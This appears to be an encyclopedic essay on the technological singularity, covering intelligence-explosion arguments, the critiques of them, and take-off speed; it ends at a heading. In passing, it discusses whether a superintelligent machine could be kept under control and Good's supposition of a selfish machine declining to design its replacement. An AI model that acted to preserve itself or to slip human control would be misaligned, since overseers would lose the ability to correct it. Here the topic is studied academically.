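# Fast take-off to superintelligence and the uplift of humanity

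## What "singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines more intelligent than people would drive technical progress faster than people could follow. Writers have used the word for two different expectations. One is that AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, months or a few years. The other is that humanity would advance along with the machines, gaining intelligence, better health and longer lives. A person can believe either without the other, though people often offer evidence for one as if it settled both.

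Both expectations usually involve *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, which appears in Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012), includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom left open whether such a system would be conscious and whether it would run on a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

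### How the word came into use

The earliest known use is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, written for the American Mathematical Society by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In a single sentence, Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. The wording is Ulam's, and it does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point where a function has no limit, finite or infinite, but Ulam did not explain how strictly von Neumann meant the term.

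The idea's focus on machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who never wrote of a singularity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) introduced the related phrase "intelligence explosion" for what would follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

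Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a recollection reproduced in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he dated the first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel discussion. In a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and complained that it had made realistic stories about the far future impossible. He argued that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

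Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, made the idea famous. It named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: a computer might "wake up", a large network and its users might wake up together, people might become so closely linked with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030. He argued by analogy that change would be fast. Animals solve new problems about as fast as natural selection can work. Humans can try things out in their heads, which is thousands of times faster, and a mind that ran such trials faster still would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of animals. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential and thought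 that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

The black-hole comparison implies that if minds greater than our own take over inventing, we cannot work out what they will invent. Vinge accordingly called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Taken literally, this is too strong, because we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Someone who cannot guess a single move of a champion chess program can still confidently predict that it will beat an amateur, because they know it is built to win. Physical limits would also apply to a superintelligence. Vinge himself guessed at what would follow the singularity later in the same essay, describing minds that communicate much faster than speech allows and that copy and merge parts of themselves. It is more defensible to claim that nobody can foresee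 a superintelligence's particular inventions and choices in any detail, and that forecasts which tacitly assume human inventors become unreliable once the inventors are no longer human.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil then brought the word to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil forecast human-level AI around 2029 and, according to the summary of the book in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a near-merger of humans and computers around 2045. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) is only partly right to treat this merger, through nanotechnology and brain-computer links, as Kurzweil's own twist on Vinge. Two of Vinge's four routes already involved enhancing people, and the best outcome Vinge could imagine was one in which humans became their own successors. Kurzweil turned this hope into a forecast with a date.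 Kurzweil's definition of the singularity, which Danaylov also quotes, describes a period of technical change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and does not mention superintelligence.

### Three schools

By 2007 the word had so many meanings that it annoyed people who used it carefully, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

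Members of the *accelerating change* school, such as Kurzweil, hold as their core claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of the claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when future technologies, including AI, will be invented.

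The *event horizon* school is named after the boundary around a black hole beyond which light cannot escape. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim, the strongest form of Vinge's, is that the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the *intelligence explosion* school. They start from the idea that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a *feedback loop*, a process whose results drive it further, as when interest left in a savings account earns more interest. The loop does not have to involve AI. Yudkowsky's example was people with brain-computer interfaces using their increased intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. The strong claim is that such a loop would run away like a nuclear chain reaction,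 with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits stopped it. The average must be above one for this to happen. If it were only 0.9, the series would die out after about ten improvements.

Yudkowsky held that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Computer chips show how each core claim makes the next more plausible. Engineers use today's chips to design better ones, so chips improve at a growing pace (accelerating change). If this progress one day yields a machine that designs chips better than any engineer, that machine can help design the hardware for its own successor (intelligence explosion). A world whose leading designers are no longer human will be stranger than any earlier one (event horizon).

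The strong versions of the three claims conflict when applied to how powerful chips will be in 2099. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone who holds the strong claim about accelerating change can extend this curve from 2007 through 46 doublings, or growth by a factor of about seventy trillion. Someone who believes in the strong event horizon has to say that this can't be predicted, since minds beyond our understanding will have done most of the designing. On the strong version of the intelligence explosion, chips would improve faster than the curve predicts, because engineers who think at the speed of transistors would not take two years over each doubling. This also contradicts the strong event horizon, because saying that progress will surge until it meets physical limits is already a prediction about what happens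 beyond the horizon.

Yudkowsky's schools classify claims better than they classify people. Danaylov objected that Vinge belongs in the intelligence explosion school as much as in the event horizon one, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports this. Vinge saw no reason why greater-than-human minds would not create still more intelligent ones, on a still shorter time scale.

### Nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, found nine meanings of the term in the literature and named people or groups who had proposed them.

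| Meaning | What it amounts to | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, Smart |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more | Flake |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces a mind smarter than humans | Singularity Institute |
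| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
| F. Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, for example when posthuman or artificial minds succeed humanity | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
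| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow | Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity at a finite date | Few, if any |

Sandberg considered the main groupings to be accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, the same as Yudkowsky's three schools. The third grouping combines the process in row C, an intelligence explosion, with the event in row D, the arrival of a superintelligent machine. That the process leads to the event is a substantive claim, since the process might come before the event, follow it, or never happen.

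Sandberg noted that many people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, in which some quantity goes to infinity (row I), and so dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Hardly anyone expects a quantity to become infinite. Row H is unusual because its proponents use the word for the point at which progress starts to slow down. Yudkowsky had already complained that this usage, which came from an FAQ by the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, was a definition with no supporting argument.

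No row covers what happens to people. Row F comes closest, because Sandberg's example lists posthuman and artificial successors together. The difference between the two is very large for anyone now alive, since posthumans might be our descendants or heavily altered versions of ourselves, while artificial minds might replace us.

Two further distinctions apply across the table. A singularity might be *local*, with one system or a small group getting far ahead of everyone else, or *global*, with the whole economy advancing together. It might also be fast or slow. Sandberg offered four time scales for judging this: the one on which computers run, the one on which engineers develop new hardware, the human one and the historical one. A single project that overtook the world in a weekend would be local and fast, while the industrial revolution, which spread across countries and generations, was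 global and slow.

### The word in 2026

In 2026 chief executives took up the word from futurists, without an agreed meaning. Kahn collected several examples. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, and the company pointed to a jump in business formation, with incorporations through one of its products more than doubling. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills" of the singularity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, declared in a speech at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that the singularity had begun (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He meant that AI had started to speed up science as a whole, and he cited its part in solving long-standing mathematical problems. Clark also quoted Vinge's definition, which requires superhuman intelligence.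 His evidence meets that definition only if the AI systems already exceed human intelligence, which is a separate claim from the one about the pace of science.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given different answers about whether the singularity has arrived. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and described progress as "one smooth curve", which borrows from two of Yudkowsky's schools. In July 2026 he said that we were now in the singularity. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained this as the point at which AI can improve itself. An analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed disagreed, arguing that AI was not yet setting its own goals or sustaining itself. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that by December Altman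 had moved back to "on the eve of the singularity". These people were judging much the same events by different criteria, and without an agreed threshold, none of them can be shown to be wrong.

Altman's post is more useful for its examples of feedback loops. In one loop, AI systems take over part of *AI research*, which is all the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems, and the research yields better AI systems. Altman called this a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, because people still did much of the work. In another loop, AI earns money that pays for more *compute*, the hardware and processing time available for training, testing and running AI systems, and the compute runs more AI. In a third, which Altman thought not far off, robots would build more robots, along with the chip factories and data centres that AI needs.

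Three ideas associated with "singularity" need separate names. The *intelligence explosion* is a mechanism in which each AI system helps to build a more capable successor, so that progress speeds up sharply. *Fast take-off* refers to the speed of the passage from AI of about human ability to superintelligence. The take-off is fast if it ends before institutions can respond. The *uplift* is an outcome, a lasting rise in the capacities of the human species as a whole.

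A fast take-off, an intelligence explosion and the uplift of humanity can each occur without the others. Sandberg described a simple model, after Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence grows at a constant rate but seems to leap because the human range is narrow and machines cross it quickly. That would be a fast take-off without an explosion. Good expected an explosion to leave human intelligence "far behind", which would not be an uplift. The last of Vinge's four routes, in which biologists improve the brain, could in principle uplift people without any superintelligent machine.

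## A superintelligence followed by an intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once someone had built a superintelligent machine. He called such a machine ultraintelligent and defined it as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could. People would have to invent only the first one, since ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

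The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied a step that Good had left implicit. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than any machine people can design. It is one of those machines, so it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

In Good's 1965 argument, the superintelligence comes before the intelligence explosion. The take-off, which might have taken human engineers fifty years, is already over when the explosion begins. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a fast take-off, although people often quote it as if it did.

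### Where the explosion starts

Later writers usually put the explosion first and treat superintelligence as its result. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the now standard account, in which human-level AI systems develop others that surpass human intelligence. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence *to* superintelligence, with each generation of systems creating a more intelligent one. In IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel attributed this version to Good himself, interpreting him to mean that a human-level AI would soon explode into one well above human level.

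This is close to what Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, though it is not what he argued in 1965. In the 1962 paper, he imagined engineers starting with a machine that had only a small lizard's potential for intelligence, then spending many times as much to match a baby's. A small further increase in cost would take them to "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

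An intelligence explosion could start below superintelligence, because the feedback loop depends only on skill at designing machines. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity will have that skill, but so could a narrower system. One that was mediocre at diplomacy and better than any engineer at building AI could start an explosion long before anyone would call it superintelligent. Chalmers noted that a system of far less than human intelligence could in principle start one too, if it could improve itself or design better successors, though he thought humans were the clearest case of a creator that could do this.

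In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defines recursive self-improvement without a threshold. He counts every case from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains taper off. By this standard, the process began years ago. By 2016 researchers had used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, and by 2022 they had used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices. AI now also helps write the code for new AI systems. None of this amounts to an explosion yet. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) treats autonomous self-improvement as the point of no return and asks whether AI has reached it.

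### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers set out the later version as a formal argument, so that an opponent would have to choose which part to deny. It uses three levels of machine intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++* is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers used "superintelligence" for AI++, which sets a much higher bar than Bostrom's definition. The premises are:

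1. *Equivalence:* there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ "before too long", absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thought "within years" would also have been a reasonable reading of "soon after". The passage from AI to AI++ could therefore take several decades even if all three premises are true.

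A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples were disasters, a lack of desire to go on, and active prevention. He kept the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. A nuclear war that destroyed the chip factories would be a defeater, but a law of nature that ruled out minds above the human level would not, because it would make one of the argument's premises false.

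The amplification premise rests on a proof by induction. AI₁ is the first AI+ system, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. The proof assumes that any system more intelligent than its creator by at least δ can create a successor that is again more intelligent by at least δ. AI₁ can then create AI₂, AI₂ can create AI₃, and the series continues until it reaches AI++. If δ is a ratio and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as AI₀. Chalmers used a hundredfold increase to illustrate how much AI++ might require.

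The argument depends on the supposition about successors, which Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For his argument to work, the thesis has to hold for only one kind of AI system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

### Speed and intelligence

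Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which AI systems design faster processors and then run on them, so they finish each design faster than the last. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a calculation of a speed explosion in 1985.

A speed explosion can happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. If an AI system with the abilities of a competent chip engineer doubled its own speed with each design it finished, it would soon do a year's work in a week, but it still couldn't solve a problem that such an engineer couldn't solve in any length of time. If instead each system in a series took ten years to design its successor, and each successor surpassed its designer by a larger margin than the last, intelligence would explode even though no machine thought any faster.

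Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, made the same distinction and compared what participants in an intelligence explosion might experience with what ordinary human observers might. If every mind and machine in a society running on computers sped up by the same factor, its members would notice no change in one another, but people outside would see a century of the society's history pass in an afternoon.

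Ord points out that several economic models of AI improving AI measure *computational efficiency*, which determines how much AI labour a given amount of compute supplies. When efficiency grows, the same computers can run a larger or faster workforce of the same quality. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also do research that makes their successors more intelligent. But he adds that a model of efficiency alone is not a model of an intelligence explosion.

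### Reaching human level, and measuring it

Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

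Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could emulate human thought, while John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers answered that the argument does not require a conventional computer. If the brain uses some special quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that uses it too. The argument does not require consciousness either, because Chalmers measured intelligence wholly by behaviour. A machine that produced superhuman designs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. The remaining objection is that a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways that nothing artificial could reproduce. Though Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, he saw little evidence for this one.

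A more troublesome objection is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. If it is a collection of loosely related skills, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no clear meaning, and all three levels lose their definitions. Chalmers replied by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". For any ability *G*, such as programming, *G′* is the highest level of *G* that a system can give to a system it builds. *G* is *self-amplifying* if people can build something with more *G* than they have, and if every later increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in *G′*. Absent defeaters, a self-amplifying ability will explode, whether or not intelligence is a single quantity. Another ability *H*, such as scientific reasoning, will explode with it if a large enough increase in *G* always brings some increase in *H*.

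This reply replaces a question about definitions with a factual one about which abilities rise together. Chalmers found it more plausible that an explosion in design ability would bring better science than that it would bring happiness. Ord gives a more current example. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord suggests that performance might level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited compute. In that case, an explosion in programming ability could leave abilities such as political judgement close to where they were.

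Chalmers's restatement leaves a second problem unsolved, because "proportionate" means nothing until someone chooses a scale. Ord illustrates this with Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength at chess. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten. It is therefore correct to say that a program gaining 400 points every decade improves steadily, as measured by Elo, and also that it improves exponentially, as measured by its odds of winning. Chalmers saw this problem and proposed using only scales that match our intuitions about intelligence. This helps little, since people have few intuitions about how much two machines differ in intelligence when both are smarter than humans. It is safer to compare particular achievements, such as how long two systems take to solve the same research problem.

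### Building something smarter than the builder

The extension premise requires a way to improve on human-level AI. Chalmers argued that people will probably reach human-level AI by an *extendible* method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train a system for longer. Brain emulation on its own does not, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent.

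The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected that such arguments confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. A brilliant violinist, for example, may not know how to produce a better violinist. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, quotes his objection at length. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad made a similar point about Alan Turing, whom Chalmers had used as an example. In Thorstad's view, plenty of people alive at the time were cleverer than Turing, yet far worse at designing intelligent machines.

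The objection succeeds against any argument that moves straight from general intelligence to design skill, including the proportionality thesis as Chalmers first stated it. It has less force against the restated argument, where design skill is itself the ability that has to grow. AI companies can also train for design skill directly instead of hoping that a clever system will turn out to have it. The leading ones have good reason to do so, since according to Ord they increasingly talk about having AI do more of the work of designing its successor.

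*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) makes the stronger claim that, on certain assumptions, no machine can design a more intelligent one. The paper ranks machines by the *computable ordinals* they know. Ordinals are numbers that continue the count past infinity, and an ordinal is computable if a program can compute the ordering it represents. Suppose that machine S₁ designs machine S₂, and so presumably knows S₂'s code and knows that S₂'s mathematical assertions are all true. S₁ can use the code to generate every ordinal that S₂ will ever recognise. Because S₁ knows that this list is correct, it can construct an ordinal larger than any on it, and so it ranks above S₂. There is one way around the result, which is for two machines to design a third together while each keeps its part of the code secret from the other.

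The weak assumption is that a designer knows its creation is truthful. The engineers who train a neural network can read all its code but cannot guarantee that its assertions are true. The result may well hold for a designer that fully understands what it builds, but people do not currently build AI with that understanding.

### Whether each step is harder than the last

Chalmers himself gave an example of how the amplification premise could fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would rise with every generation, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

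The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that believers in such an explosion had misunderstood both intelligence and how self-improving systems behave. In his summary of the essay, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that intelligence is always tied to a situation. A brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture, and he thinks the environment currently limits our intelligence more than the brain does. His argument exposes a gap in Good's reasoning. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses any one person, but thousands of people will have built it, with tools and knowledge inherited from millions more. The machine could outdo each of them individually and still be a worse designer than all of them together.

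Good gave a partial answer in 1962. Machines could pass information to one another directly and so act as a single machine, while the members of a human committee have to talk. A civilisation of AI systems might then replace the civilisation that built the first one. This deals with the shortage of minds, but a civilisation also supplies things other than mental work. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an AI Podcast interview, Chollet accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but he expected no explosion because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

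Yudkowsky answered Chollet within days in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower for reshaping the world almost by magic. Yudkowsky called this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. He added that self-improvement was only one way AI might gain ability, and that Go programs had recently improved very fast without it. The chimpanzee comparison is a fair reply about how much a large lead in intelligence would matter, but it does not show that each improvement makes the next one easier, which was the point in dispute.

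Thorstad's paper has the most detailed case against the amplification premise. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that growth will then stay extremely fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude. He thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, because fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

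Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the same of machine intelligence. Researchers find the easy ideas first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. A single slow component can also hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the computation runs only ten times faster. Resources and the laws of physics also limit growth. Finally, exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains at chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, so exponential growth in intelligence might require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

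Thorstad also found little support for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's writing, where the main evidence was that the modest difference between Turing and an average person had made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". As Thorstad says, this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries still lay ahead. He made a similar objection to Bostrom, who had assumed that computers double in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant research effort. In fact, the effort needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

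But the history of chips can also count against Thorstad. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for more than forty years, even as the research behind each doubling became steadily less productive, because companies kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad acknowledges that his claim is about how much a given amount of research yields, not how much research AI might supply. If better AI adds research labour faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns, but only measurement can settle whether this happens.

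Ord was not writing about Thorstad, but his point about scales weakens Thorstad's evidence from games. Thorstad measured progress at chess and Go in Elo, and linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. A straight line on an Elo chart therefore cannot rule out exponential growth in intelligence, though Ord's point does not show that such growth has happened.

Thorstad's objections also depend on how far the explosion has to go. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know now, but they do when small losses compound over many rounds of improvement. His case is therefore strong against AI++, which would be as far above us as we are above mice, and against Loosemore and Goertzel's minimum of a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence. It is weaker against a superintelligence that is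 far more capable than the best humans, because that might be only a few rounds away.

### A ceiling on intelligence

Even without diminishing returns, intelligence might have a maximum. Hutter raised this possibility to ask what it could mean for intelligence to explode. Some tasks clearly have a best possible performance. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a much cleverer player can't do better than one who never loses. If intelligence is a score across many such tasks, it has a highest possible value, and machines that approached that value could gain only in speed. Walsh similarly argued that an AI system might improve itself infinitely many times and still never pass a fixed level, just as someone who walks half the remaining distance each day never arrives.

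Chalmers accepted that physics limits intelligence but saw little reason to think that humans are near the limit. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had reached it so recently. In 1962, Good had thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling for machines. If there was one, he wrote, the main hope of an explosion would lie with specially bred human geniuses, who might then find a way to remove the ceiling.

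Ord lists possible ceilings on AI progress that are lower than the limits set by physics. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information that an AI system would need to learn certain skills. Progress could stall at any of these ceilings, and two explosions that started from different AI systems could stop at different levels of intelligence. Even if humans are far below the absolute limit, a particular line of AI systems may not be able to get anywhere near it.

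### Deciding not to build the next machine

Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion was most likely to be prevented by people's motives. They might decide against building AI+, or governments might forbid it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would probably not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

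The machines might also stop the series of increasingly intelligent systems. In 1962, Good noted that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers thought a single AI+ that greatly valued creating more intelligent systems might be enough to continue the series, if it came first. If other AI+ systems already existed, they might hold it back.

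By 2026 such defeaters had become practical proposals. Ord lists several restrictions that laws, industry standards or companies' own policies could impose, including a monthly limit on capability increases and compulsory pauses at set levels. If these restrictions worked, they could stop an explosion without making any of Chalmers's premises false, because each premise covers only what will happen without defeaters.

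### How long it takes, and what happens to people

The induction behind the amplification premise does not specify how long each generation lasts. At 10 per cent a generation, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, which is about four years if each takes a month and nearly five centuries if each takes a decade. Chalmers got from "eventually" to "soon after" by also assuming that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Faster hardware shortens the thinking in each generation, but it does less to speed up experiments and factory construction. Compound growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years.

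The premises also don't cover what happens to people. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He famously wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted this condition in 1993 and replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Neither the condition nor Vinge's doubt follows from the argument for an explosion, which applies equally to docile and hostile machines.

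Chalmers thought people could take part in the intelligence explosion. He counted a person with computer implants in the brain as an artificial system, so a sufficiently enhanced human would qualify as AI+ and could help design the next round of enhancements. But he expected biological tissue to limit such a brain's speed and perhaps its intelligence. Enhancement that kept a biological core would therefore be "at best a first stage", after which either people would give up that core or wholly artificial systems would overtake them.

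## What makes a take-off fast

The fast take-off hypothesis is the claim that AI will go from about human ability to superintelligence too quickly for institutions to respond while it is happening. The practical worry, described in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is that problems would arrive too quickly for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

A "fast" take-off can refer to how long the take-off lasts, whether capability jumps or climbs smoothly, whether one project pulls ahead of the rest of the world, or whether AI improving itself is the cause. People who argue about fast and slow take-offs often disagree about something other than duration. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) described the dispute as one between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration spread more widely, but both could take the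 same number of months.

### Length, smoothness, lead and cause

Measuring how long a take-off lasts requires an agreed start and finish, and AI may never be level with people in every field at once. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the ways people use the term, reports that the researcher Tobias Baumann expects AI to surpass people in some fields but not others. He would rather measure how quickly AI's share of the world's economic activity rises.

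Whether a take-off is smooth depends on how its progress compares with the earlier trend. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If chess programs had been gaining 50 Elo points a year and a new one gained 500 at once, that would be a ten-year jump. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that a continuous take-off, one without jumps, can still eventually become very fast.

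A take-off is local if one project ends up able to outstrip the rest of the world. A fast take-off need not be local. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could double the world economy within months, but he expects many firms to share in the growth, with none far ahead.

AI might improve quickly because AI systems are doing the research, or because people find a better method or buy far more computers. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of explosive self-improvement, now thinks ordinary work by human researchers may produce leaps large enough to reach superintelligence before self-improvement does. Self-improvement is also a matter of degree, as Ord's definition allows. Eric Drexler, who expects AI to consist of many specialised services, adds that a system may do almost all the work of improving itself, or the whole world may share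 in that work.

### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by how long they last. A *slow* take-off lasts decades or centuries, a *moderate* one months or years, and a *fast* one minutes, hours or days. A take-off lasting decades would give governments time to pass laws and engineers time to test each slightly stronger system before building the next, but one lasting a few hours would not. The scale has a gap, since a take-off of three weeks is too long to be fast and too short to be moderate. Bostrom's take-off ends at what he called strong superintelligence, a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. A machine that only surpassed the best human in every field would not have reached that level.

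Bostrom explained the speed with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. If a company doubles its effort while the difficulty stays the same, the system improves twice as fast, but if the difficulty doubles too, the pace does not change.

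*Superintelligence 6*, a guide that Grace wrote for a reading group on the book, sets out Bostrom's argument. He expected the effort put into improving AI to rise once it reached human level, because success would attract interest and money. Effort would rise even faster after *crossover*, the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Improvement might also become easier at the same time. One last insight could complete a system whose other parts were ready, a machine that had learned to read well could quickly absorb the internet, and a project could grow many times over by buying hardware. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

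Grace found this case weak. The ratio holds by definition, so the argument rests on how effort and difficulty will change, and Bostrom gave no quantities for either. Crossover may also be far off. If Google makes its search 10 per cent faster and its staff spend half a per cent of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05 per cent of their time, so its next improvements come only about 0.05 per cent faster. A project would have to produce a large share of everything it depends on before this feedback sped up its work much.

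Grace also doubted that easy gains would still be available at human level. Developers don't need a human-level machine to buy more computers or feed a system the contents of the internet, so she expected them to have done both by then. Companies did train language models on much of the web's text, using enormous amounts of hardware, when the models were still well below human level at most work.

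### Christiano's test

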